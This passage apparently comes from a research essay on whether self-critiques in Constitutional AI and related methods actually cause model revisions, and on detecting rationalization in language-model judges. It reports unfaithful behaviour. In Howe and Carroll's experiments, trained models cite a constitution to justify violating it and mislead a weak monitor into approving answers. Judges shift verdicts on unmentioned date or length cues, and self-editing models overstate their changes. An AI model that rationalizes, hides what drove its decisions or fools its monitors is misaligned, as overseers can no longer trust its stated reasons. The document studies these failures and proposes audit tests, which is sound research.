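The replacement argument fails as soon as the critique is the target. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a question x together with an answer y that was often wrong, and trained it to write a critique of that answer. Training maximises

log p_θ(c | x, y)

so a soup recipe in place of the critique would produce a model that writes soup recipes. They had GPT-4o write 50,000 critiques of answers to questions that were mostly about mathematics. At test time the trained model answered questions directly, without criticising anything first.

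The model trained on critiques answered maths questions better than models trained on good answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model for mathematics, averaged 57.1% on six maths benchmarks after training on critiques, compared with 50.4% after training on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. When Wang, Yue and Chen used shorter critiques, about as long as ordinary answers, the model still averaged 55.2%, so the extra text doesn't explain the gain.

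The method guarantees that the critiques affect the weights, but not that the effect follows from what they assert. In a sample of 50 critiques, about 20% contained mistakes, such as missing an error or objecting to a correct step, and the model trained on these just as it did on the others. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini raised the average to only 52.0%, which suggests that quality matters. But a critique of a wrong solution often includes parts of the right one, and the model may have learned from those parts rather than from the criticism. One could test whether the content matters by pairing each question with a competent critique of some other answer and measuring how much of the gain remained.

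The formula also raises the probability that the model will object to a bad answer when shown one, but nothing in it lowers the probability that the model will give that answer when asked. In mathematics, learning to critique evidently improved the model's own answers. With values it might not. A model could learn to write that VeryEasyHack invades the neighbour's privacy and still recommend it. The experiments don't settle this, because they tested reasoning tasks and used critiques from a stronger model. When Wang, Yue and Chen had the model criticise and refine its own answers, it did worse than when it answered directly, because it overlooked real errors and flagged correct solutions.

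### A critique in the teacher's context

A critique can also shape an update without being the target. In self-distillation, one model plays two parts. As the student it sees only the question and writes an answer. As the teacher it also has a critique c of that answer in its context, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Each token then gets an advantage of its own:

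Aₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the model begins its answer to the wifi request with "Sure" 80% of the time, but would do so only 10% of the time with the critique about privacy in its context. The advantage of "Sure" is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes the word less likely. Replacing the critique with a soup recipe changes the advantage, and therefore the trained weights, even though the prompt and the answer are the same.

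Kara and Ersoy tried this on maths problems with a small model and a larger critic that had the correct solution. The trained model answered correctly in 36% of attempts when the teacher received a critique that went through the answer step by step, 31% when the teacher received only the correct solution, and 20% with plain rewards. The test had just 30 problems, and each figure is the best among several saved versions of the model, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

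Their token-by-token measurements are more informative. When the critic approved a step by copying it out, the tokens of that step received positive advantages. When it wrote only that the step was correct, the advantages were mostly negative. Without the student's wording in its context, the teacher tended to phrase the step differently, and training penalised the student for the difference. The critique caused the update in both cases, but in the second the update discouraged a step the critique had approved, so an auditor who read "this step is correct" in the log would get the direction of the change wrong.

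*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) found that a teacher with the correct solution in its context failed to locate the student's errors when it only assigned probabilities, but could find them when it first wrote a critique. The training set was 320 puzzles, and the model always had the solution when it wrote a critique, so this isn't evidence about a model that judges its own conduct unaided. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) similarly places a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, in the teacher's context to avoid compressing it into a single reward. A constitution would fit naturally in place of the rubric.

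### Loops that rewrite a prompt

Some self-improving systems do not change their weights. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either committed the change with a written rationale or declared that it was finished. The models were told to do as they liked, to become happier, or to become better by their own standards. Stroganov ran each model three times under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions, but he let one GPT-4o run continue to 101.

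In this kind of loop, the whole change is readable text, so anyone can compare a rationale with the edit it describes. The two often have little in common. Grok-4 described one version as a "genuine step forward" towards a more health-conscious assistant, but the edit only added the words "health literacy" to a list. GPT-4o called another version a "remarkable evolution", though it kept the same eight sections and replaced adjectives, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". Nobody can make this comparison after a gradient update, which slightly changes the values of billions of weights.

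Reading the edit doesn't reveal what it does to the model's behaviour, so Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated new answers under the old and the new prompt. The same model then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and he counted a choice only if it stayed the same when the answers switched places. For GPT-4o, no choice stayed the same in 20 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the new prompt's answer in seven out of ten, mostly on the first change from an empty prompt. GPT-5.1 chose the old prompt's answer in eight of 18 and the new prompt's in three. These figures are rough, with one answer per prompt and 76 comparisons in all, and they measure quality, not values. Stroganov also found that honesty and curiosity recurred in the prompts, but he notes that this concerns what the prompts contain and not how the models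 act.

A readable edit also doesn't show that the stated reason produced it. The models wrote each draft first and added a rationale when they committed it, so the rationale could at most explain why the draft was kept. GPT-4o committed 243 of its 252 drafts, so its evaluations could have had very little effect on which ones it kept. Opus 4.5 rejected 63 of 88, so its evaluations may well have determined which edits it kept.

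## Whether the revision depends on the critique

Constitutional AI trains on the revisions and not the critiques, so a critique can change the model's values only by changing a revision, unless someone also filters the entries by their critiques. Researchers have tested whether critiques change revisions by removing the critiques and by swapping them.

### The first ablation

Bai and colleagues ran the simplest version of the test in 2022. They had models of several sizes revise their answers, either directly or after writing a critique, and scored both sets of revisions with a preference model trained on human judgments of harmlessness. Revisions written after a critique scored better for small models. They report no noticeable difference for large models, although they write in the caption to their graph that revisions written after a critique always scored slightly better.

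They also read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model. Its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. One would expect this if the instruction to remove harmful content caused most of the improvement. The prompt also contained worked examples of critiques and revisions, because the model sometimes wrote one when it should have written the other. The model therefore had examples of good revisions to follow before it criticised anything.

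Bai and colleagues still kept the critique step, because it "may provide more transparency into the model's reasoning process". Critics have pointed out that the ablation undermines this reason. A critique shows the reasoning behind a revision only if the model relied on the critique to make it. If a large model revises about as well without the critique, and the critique is often wrong, then the log may give readers an inaccurate account of how the revision was made. Bai and colleagues' second reason, that critiques may help a model find subtler harms, holds up better. If a model notices a harm only when it spells out its objections, the critique matters in that case, but an average over mostly blatantly harmful requests would hardly show it.

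The result for large models doesn't prove that their critiques had no effect, either. The critique may have been one of several causes that were each enough to produce the revision. There may also have been little room for improvement, since the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Bai and colleagues also warn that preference-model scores become less reliable at the high end. A harmlessness score wouldn't detect the effect of a critique that changed only the reason given for a refusal. When the script drew from a longer list of principles, the scores stayed about the same, though Bai and colleagues thought the revisions became more varied.

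The comparison also ends at the revisions, since Bai and colleagues used critiqued revisions for all their main results. (Anthropic later ablated a whole constitution-guided rewriting step, which is a different question from whether a critique within it matters.)

### A critique or just a second attempt

A revision can be better than the first answer just because the model tried again. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried to separate this effect from that of the critique at OpenAI. They trained models on human-written examples to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise summaries and improve them. In one example, the task is to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the first answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised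 answer adds Minecraft. This example alone doesn't show that the critique caused the improvement, because the story names Minecraft and a model might have noticed it on a second reading.

Saunders and colleagues therefore compared improvements made after a critique with direct improvements, made without one. The critiqued versions seemed to do better only when the model had written several critiques and the researchers used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight fresh answers and keeping the best used roughly the same compute and worked about as well. Writing eight direct improvements and keeping the best may have worked better. The results are noisy, and small models hardly improved their summaries with or without critiques. Harmful answers may be easier to fix than summaries, since even a small model can replace advice with a refusal.

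*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) splits the gain from a second model into three parts: solving the problem from scratch, being told to review, and seeing the first draft's content. On multiple-choice questions, solving from scratch explained most of the changes whose source was clear. On programming problems, the instruction to review more often helped, and the draft's content more often did harm. These experiments vary the draft, not a critique, but they show how a second answer can improve without using the text it is supposed to build on.

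Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, repeated the critique ablation in mathematics. Their system writes eight solutions to a problem. In each of four rounds, the model rewrites or extends every solution, criticises it and corrects it, and at the end the most common answer wins. In the ablated version, the model makes its corrections without seeing a critique. These are the percentages of problems solved by two small Qwen models, one of them specialised in mathematics:

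| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-1.5B, no critique | Qwen2.5-1.5B, critique | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no critique | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| AMC | 27.5 | 32.5 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 23.0 | 24.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| MATH500 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

Critiques helped in nine of the ten comparisons and made no difference in the other. The average gain was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. But each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and the table gives no margins of error.

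The critiques improved accuracy far less than the rest of the procedure did. On MATH500, the smaller model scored 29.4% when it voted among eight solutions. Four rounds of rewriting without critiques raised this to 55.6%, and adding critiques raised it to 58.0%. No version of the system received an uninformative critique of the same length, so the comparison can't establish Bilal and colleagues' conclusion that the critiques supply useful feedback and not just extra text.

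### Corrections that no critique mentions

A model may also correct a fault that its critique leaves out. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models can detect more flaws than they describe. They compared two ways of choosing between two answers to the same question. In one, the model judged how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower likelihood. In the other, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques lack.

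The first method picked better summaries and better solutions to a logic puzzle, while critiques did better on addition and on a reading test. For summaries, the gap did not shrink as models grew. Some of what the model detects may not be a flaw, but the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor. Still, anything it detects but leaves out of the critique can affect the revision, and the log will then record only one of several reasons for the rewrite.

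Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that models can correct an error without writing any criticism of it. They inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working that the models write before their final answer. In one case, the working reached $20 because of the error, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On grade-school maths problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family silently corrected the error in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. They also made silent corrections on newly written problems, which they couldn't have memorised, and when the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty working.

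Phan and colleagues then calculated the average difference between the models' internal activity after faulty working and after correct working. Adding this difference to a model's activity made the model better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. Part of what produces a correction can therefore be internal activity that does not appear in the text.

With the models' own mistakes, silent correction fell to less than 2% of cases, probably because models can't recognise most of the mistakes they make. The harmful answers in Constitutional AI may be more like the inserted slips. The model that recommended VeryEasyHack had learned to be helpful and little else, so it probably recognised the break-in and complied anyway. If so, it could correct the answer as soon as the script prompted it for a harmless one, whatever its critique contained.

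### What revisers do with exact feedback

It is easiest to judge whether a revision follows its critique, and so passes the control test, when the right change is beyond dispute. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count plus phrases the text must keep. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them.

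Across three kinds of rule, with 480 cases of each, the average success rates of 19 models ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The best current models can therefore almost always act on precise criticism, at least over several attempts. Among the other models, size doesn't reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases, while the larger Qwen3 32B succeeded in 56.0%. Differences in the first draft don't explain such gaps. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of 8 to 14 billion parameters started from identical drafts, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'.

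Jiang and colleagues also held a draft fixed and varied only the requested change in length. If the feedback controlled the revision, a request to cut ten words would shorten the text by ten words. For one Qwen3 model, the median change was zero for every request they tried between cutting ten words and adding twenty. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Each model's pattern recurred on new texts, with correlations above 0.85, so the errors were systematic.

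The same feedback also had different effects depending on what else was in the model's context. Some models kept returning to text they had already produced. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier exchanges but kept the current draft and feedback, Llama 3.1 8B was 42 points more likely to produce something new at the next step, but its eventual success rate rose by only 11 points. So even a complete and correct critique may have little effect on a revision, and readers can't tell from the critique alone whether it had any.

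### Swapped critiques and measured uptake

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended writing, which, like moral criticism, leaves more room for interpretation than word counts do. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same responses under four conditions and scored the results on a benchmark where the originals averaged 72.33 out of 100. The revisions gained 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a fixed, general critique, 0.55 with a critique of some other response, and 2.78 with a critique written for the response itself.

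The mismatched critiques came from the same critic and had the same style, so neither the presence of a critique nor its tone can explain the difference. This is good evidence that what a critique asserts influences the revision. However, about a third of the improvement also occurred without any critique.

Kim and colleagues trained that critic to help this reviser. When they used critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without that training, the gain was 1.49 points, only about half a point more than with no critique. Constitutional AI did not train its critic this way, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide to how much its critiques affected the revisions.

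The training used a score for whether the reviser uses the critique. A judge model reads the task, original, critique and revision together and assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, and whether the criticized aspect improves. A critique that is only plausible scores lower than one the reviser can use.

A higher-rated critique can have less effect on the revision. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, a judge rated a 32-billion-parameter critic's critique 9.00 out of 10 and an 8-billion-parameter critic's 8.33. The smaller critic proposed local changes, such as adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's part, and the reviser made most of them, for an uptake rating of 8.75. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. The reviser adopted only fragments of it, for an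 uptake rating of 3.50. An auditor who selected the best-argued critiques in a log could therefore be selecting ones that had little effect.

A swap test is still needed, because a reviser that would have added a rival anyway gets the same uptake rating.

Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer its revisions to its first drafts. Its score rose by 3.63 points with revisions guided by the trained critic and by 3.08 with those guided by gpt-oss-120B. The two sets of revisions had differed by 1.29 points, but the trained models differed by only 0.55. One likely reason is that the training set included only revisions that a judge had preferred to the original, which excluded many of the failures caused by poor critiques. Such filtering can weaken the effect of critiques on the final model, even when they shape the revisions.

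### From maths and writing to values

Of these experiments, only the 2022 ablation by Bai and colleagues isolates the critique in a task about values. *Statutory AI* (2026) comes close, comparing critique and revision based on a constitution with critique and revision based on statutes. Judge models rated the answers against legal norms, and the measured vulnerability fell by at least 42 percentage points with the constitution and at least 52 with the statutes. The choice of norms therefore seems to matter, but the comparison changes the whole procedure, so it can't show that the critiques caused the difference.

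How far the other results carry over depends largely on what a critique gives the reviser that it doesn't already have. Jiang and colleagues used a program that supplied exact word counts, which language models are bad at working out. Kim and colleagues used a critic that had learned what its reviser could use. In the standard self-critique loop, one model writes both the critique and the revision, so the critique contains no fact that the reviser lacks. The critique can still help by working something out, or by committing the revision to one of several considerations. Since declining to help with a break-in takes little working out, the small gains in mathematics may overstate how much a critique contributes to the decision to refuse.

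A critique can affect the revision more when the request is harder. If a father asks how to read his teenage daughter's messages, a model could refuse, explain the software, or suggest talking to her first. A critique about her privacy could lead to a different answer than one about her safety, much as different critiques lead to different stories.

Swapping critiques can reveal their effect only if the results have room to differ. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) compares training sets that differed only in their critiques, which were relevant, borrowed from unrelated problems, or replaced by one stock sentence. On GSM8K, one of the easier benchmarks, all three versions scored between 85.5% and 85.7%, but the model had scored 85.3% before this training, so the benchmark could hardly have distinguished them. Requests that a model always refuses have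 the same problem. A better test would use requests on which the model's revisions vary, swap the critiques, and record both the model's decision and the reasons it gives. If only the reasons changed, the critiques would control how the model explains a refusal but not whether it refuses.

Stronger models may also need critiques less but follow them more closely. Critiques helped the larger models less in Constitutional AI, and they helped the stronger of the two maths models less. But when Kim and colleagues gave the same critique to a larger reviser, uptake rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points out of 10. Combining these trends is a conjecture, because they come from different tasks and Jiang and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. If it holds for values, deleting a current model's critiques would change its revisions very little, but replacing them with different critiques could change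 the revisions a lot.

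## How after-the-fact rationalization shows up

People often explain their choices with reasons that didn't affect those choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues later found an effect they call choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that only the other face had, such as earrings.

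The researchers could recognise these reasons as rationalizations only because they controlled the real cause. Tests on language models use the same approach. The experimenter varies a factor that might affect a verdict and checks whether that factor appears among the stated reasons.

### How a loop produces rationalizations

A language model writes from left to right, so nothing it writes can affect what it has already written. Many prompts for judge models put the verdict before the explanation. The explanation then can't have produced the verdict, though it may still correctly describe what did. In Constitutional AI, the critique comes before the revision, but the model's instructions are to identify ways in which the answer was harmful, not to decide whether it was. The model therefore has to find reasons for a conclusion it was given. That probably explains why the model raised a concern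 about young children in one critique of the shoplifting answer, once the illegal advice was gone.

Other methods deliberately have a model write reasons for an answer it has been given. The best known is STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and applies it to judges. In STaR, a model answers questions with written reasoning, and developers train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Because this leaves out the questions the model got wrong, developers show it the correct answers to those questions and ask for reasoning that leads to them, a step called rationalization. The training example omits the hint, so the reasoning appears to have come before the answer.

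Mahan and colleagues showed a model two answers, A and B, along with the choice recorded in a preference dataset, and had it write reasons for that choice. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write the reasons r and then the verdict v, given the prompt x:

L = − log p(r | x, A, B) − log p(v | x, A, B, r)

The reasons in the training data were written to justify a verdict already given, but the trained judge writes its reasons first and they can affect its verdict, so text that began as a rationalization may become a cause. The trained judge was not reliable. On new comparisons from the same dataset, it agreed with the recorded choice about 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the untrained model, but it did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench, a benchmark of other comparisons. Mahan and colleagues suspect this happened because the reasons in the training data differed too much from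 those the model would write on its own.

A judge model can often give plausible reasons for either verdict. In one example, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean, and one answer names two while the other names three. An untrained judge preferred the longer answer for its detail. A judge trained on its own reasoning noted the same detail but preferred the shorter answer because the user had asked for two. A model could have written either critique to justify a verdict it had already reached.

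Rewards can also lead to rationalization when they favour a conclusion that the principles forbid. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, which reasoned in writing before each answer. One run rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Each of four other runs rewarded recommending one type of option (risky, safe, immediate or delayed). Howe and Carroll introduced a constitution only at test time, and it required the opposite of what they had rewarded.

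Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the constitution less and less, but they still used it to justify their answers. One model concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society, because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a conclusion one already favours. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the models' reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose with training in all five settings. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of Gemini's.

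Reading the model's reasoning made a weak monitor worse at judging its answers. Howe and Carroll had the original Llama 3 8B check whether answers followed the constitution, with and without the reasoning. As training went on, reading the reasoning led the monitor to approve more and more answers it had correctly rejected when it saw them alone. Gemini made this mistake at most twice in about 60 cases. An auditor who can't recognize misleading arguments in a log may therefore do better to look only at the answers.

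Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on test sets of about 60 questions. In the main version, they also asked the model what it thought was right before it went through the constitution, which invites rationalization. A stricter prompt improved compliance, but motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly. Their set-up also differs from Constitutional AI, where the principles help determine the reward. Rationalization is a greater danger in a loop that runs several times. If a quirk of the preference model gives the model a leaning in one round, its critiques in the next round may use the constitution to justify that leaning.

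Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning isn't the same as unfaithful reasoning. A model can exactly report reasoning that is slanted. A critique containing such reasoning might even pass the necessity test, if the model would have obeyed the constitution without the argument. But an earlier reward created the bias that directed the argument, and the critique doesn't mention that reward.

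An auditor can test for four signs of rationalization. A cue may change the verdict without any critique mentioning it. The verdict may be readable from the model's internal state before the critique begins. A new principle may change what the critique cites without changing the verdict. The cited reason may also fail to predict verdicts on similar cases.

### An unmentioned cue moves the verdict

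Turpin and colleagues (2023) used this test on written reasoning by adding hints to questions, and found that models followed the hints without mentioning them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to six models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Each judge compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave a short reason for each verdict. The researchers labelled one text in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels.

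Swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first explanation by 30 percentage points, and none of its reasons mentioned a date. Claude 3 Haiku's rate changed by 71 points on creative texts, and its reasons didn't mention dates either. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with GPT-4o and Gemini, also found that verdicts changed with such labels while the reasons never mentioned them. These are older models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

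Mentioning the cue did not mean resisting it. On factual explanations, Qwen3-235B referred to the dates in 57% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, yet swapping the labels shifted their choices by 32 and 37 points. On creative texts the shifts were nearly as large, but Qwen mentioned the dates in only 5% of its reasons and Gemma never did. A judge that discloses a cue in one kind of task may therefore conceal it in another. (A date can be a fair consideration for a factual explanation, but then the judge should mention it.)

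A critique that doesn't mention a cue may still be accurate. If swapping labels changes 30% of the verdicts, most of the others may not have depended on the label, and critiques that leave it out may be correct. To show that a particular critique left out a cue that affected its verdict, the auditor has to swap the cue in that log entry. She also finds only the cues she thinks to test. In a self-training loop, she could start with the order and length of the two answers, since both already vary across the log.

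Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, also examined how explanations change when the verdict does not. They tested five small open judges on 1,000 summaries. In most experiments, the judge compared two paraphrases by the same model, so there was little real difference between them. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers showed these labels, swapped them, replaced them with uninformative badges, or left them out.

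When reversing the labels left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations still leaned towards the description of the favoured label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's. For the other three judges, the share was at most about 10%. Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the two explanations would be nearly opposite, which is hard to believe when both defend the same verdict on the same texts. The share of explanations that leaned towards the favoured label is better evidence, though some changes in wording may be harmless.

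In another experiment, the judges first gave a verdict under reversed labels and then saw the true ones. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. Asking them to reason about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first made almost no difference. Tapwal and colleagues then had the judges write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and locked the notes before asking for scores and a verdict. With locked notes, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

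Part of this improvement probably comes from ties, since a judge that finds no difference between two options has less reason to change its verdict. Without labels, judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while judges that answered directly almost never did. The notes could also be biased, because the judge saw the labels while writing them. The study reports no margins of error.

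The unlocked criteria sometimes made rationalization worse. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 48% to 70% of the explanations from judges that reasoned by criteria echoed the cue, compared with 30% to 55% from judges that answered directly. A judge that favors long answers can present that preference as a judgment about completeness. A constitution may have a similar effect, because its principles give the model more respectable terms for defending a preference.

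### The verdict is readable before the critique begins

A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and the numbers passed between layers are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as the model's eventual answer. If a probe can predict a verdict before the model has written any of its critique, the critique may be unnecessary for reaching that verdict.

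In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. They counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and they excluded reasoning that mentioned the hint.

Probes on the activations just before the reasoning began predicted these switches about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all of the reasoning, and probes on the activations at the end did better. Mirtaheri and Belkin could also recover which option the hint had favoured from the activations at the start and near the end, but hardly at all from those in the middle. Someone reading the model's written reasoning might therefore think the model had stopped considering the hint, although the hint was about to affect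 the answer.

An early prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. A probe might learn that the model follows hints on difficult questions, for example, and so predict the hinted option even when the model needs its written reasoning to reach it.

A probe can also miss a verdict that the activations already determine. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 41 judges by replacing the activations at one layer with those from another run. For the median judge, the earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the verdict was 58% of the way through the network. But when they applied the model's own output step to each layer, they could not read off the final verdict until 91% of the way through. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the verdict could be flipped at an earlier layer than it could be read. They tried only ten depths per judge, so the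 figures are approximate.

These depths describe where the model computes a verdict, not what happens before it writes a critique. The study examined verdicts but not written reasons, so it can't show that a judge decides first and explains afterwards. But its method suggests a better test for critiques. An experimenter could save a critique, go back to the point just before it, and replace the activations there with those from a run that reached the opposite verdict. The experimenter would then force the model to write the saved critique word for word before giving its verdict. If the verdict still flipped, the edit must have affected it without changing the critique's text.

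Mukherjee and Sitaram also traced two biases inside the judges. Disabling a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) reduced the preference for answers in a certain position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction in the activations linked to length changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, slightly past neutral. An auditor could use such edits to look for hidden cues without changing the text. If a judge rejects an answer for invading privacy but accepts it once its sensitivity to length is removed, the critique left out a factor that affected the verdict.

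A judge's activations can also contain a good reason that its verdict doesn't reflect. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. Probes on their activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the effects of length, position and other surface features. If a judge drew on this information for its critique, the critique could be right about the answers and still have nothing to do with the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram show that the information can be read from the activations and that edits can change the verdict, but they leave open whether the judge actually used the information.

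### A new principle changes only the citation

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem. Answer A says the poem is weak, which is true, and answer B falsely calls it promising. A principle about honesty favours A, and one about kindness favours B. The auditor gives the judge each principle several times and compares the verdicts and critiques. If the judge always picks B, and under the honesty principle claims that B is more honest about the poem's potential, the principle has affected only the reason the judge gives.

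The two principles have to support different verdicts, or the auditor would suspect sound judges. Privacy and legality support the same verdict in the wifi example, so they wouldn't work. The auditor would also have to run the comparisons again, because although Constitutional AI drew its principles at random, each pair of answers received only one verdict.

Howe and Carroll's results illustrate what a failure might look like. They trained one model to recommend safe options and another to recommend risky ones, then showed each a constitution that required the opposite. Both models increasingly followed their training while arguing from the constitution they were shown. The models differed in both training and constitution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the constitution's effect, but it does separate the principles a model cites from the preference that guides it.

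A verdict that stays the same when the principle in the prompt changes is not necessarily arbitrary, however. A model may have learned a commitment to kindness in earlier training that outweighs any principle in the prompt. In that case, a principle produced the verdict, but the critique cites the wrong one. The test can also make a critique that had no effect look like a cause, since the principle may have changed the verdict directly.

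### The cited reason fails on similar cases

A reason for one verdict usually has implications for others. o3-mini cited emoji as a strength of one set of advertisements, which implies that emoji should count in favour of other sets too. An auditor could move the emoji to the rival set, change nothing else, and rerun the comparison. If o3-mini still chose the set that had lost its emoji, the emoji probably didn't decide the original comparison.

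One such change is weak evidence about a whole log. For a broader test, which researchers call a simulatability test, the auditor could show one group of people a sample of past comparisons with the verdicts, and show another group the same sample with the critiques included. Both groups then predict the judge's verdicts on new pairs. If the second group does no better, the critiques added no useful information about how the judge chooses.

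The new pairs need to distinguish the cited reason from other possible reasons for the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram could predict the human-preferred answer in RewardBench 2 with 96% accuracy from length alone. On data like that, a critique that praised quality would predict the judge's verdicts even if the judge chose only by length. The auditor would need pairs in which both answers are the same length, or pairs in which the better answer has the length that usually loses.

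Failed predictions can be misleading too. A judge may care about privacy but accept a small intrusion to prevent a serious injury, so a reader who applied the privacy critique mechanically would predict the wrong verdict. Before seeing the verdicts, the auditor should therefore decide which cases are similar enough for the reason to apply. Otherwise she could explain away every failure as an exception.

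### Repairing and training explanations

Defenders of logged critiques can reply that developers can fix unfaithful explanations, for example by having the model criticise its own explanations. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tried this with four small models on three sets of reasoning questions. They inserted a word into each question and, when it changed the model's answer, counted the explanation as unfaithful if it did not contain that word.

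By this measure, 54.8% of the original explanations were unfaithful, and 47.6% still were after three rounds of free-form critique and revision. The critiques added little, since writing 20 explanations and keeping the most typical one reduced the figure to 49.7%. A list of the words that seemed to matter most to the answer worked better, reducing the figure to 36.0%, or to 37.2% when the model drew up the list itself.

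An explanation scores higher on this measure for repeating a word, even if it misrepresents the word's role. Explanations also got longer with each round, which gave them more chances to include the word. The answer stayed the same throughout, so a better explanation can't have produced it, though it may help an auditor find what produced the answer.

In July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues went further in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* and rewarded faithful explanations directly. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he wants to help. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might instead answer that he wants to take the credit. The explanation should mention the secrecy if it changes the answer and leave it out otherwise.

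Let I be 1 if the insertion changes the answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward is

r = 1 if M = I, and r = 0 otherwise

Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would therefore earn only half the possible reward. Their main measure was the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset, which is zero for a model that mentions insertions regardless of whether they changed the answer and one for a model that mentions only and all of those that did.

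With inserted words, training raised this correlation from close to zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. If a model mentions the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.54 means that I and M agree in about 77% of cases. For inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, the reported correlations are 0.664 and 0.607. The paper gives the same two figures for models that learned only to answer whether an insertion had changed their decision. Two different tasks are unlikely to produce identical results, so one pair may be a copying error.

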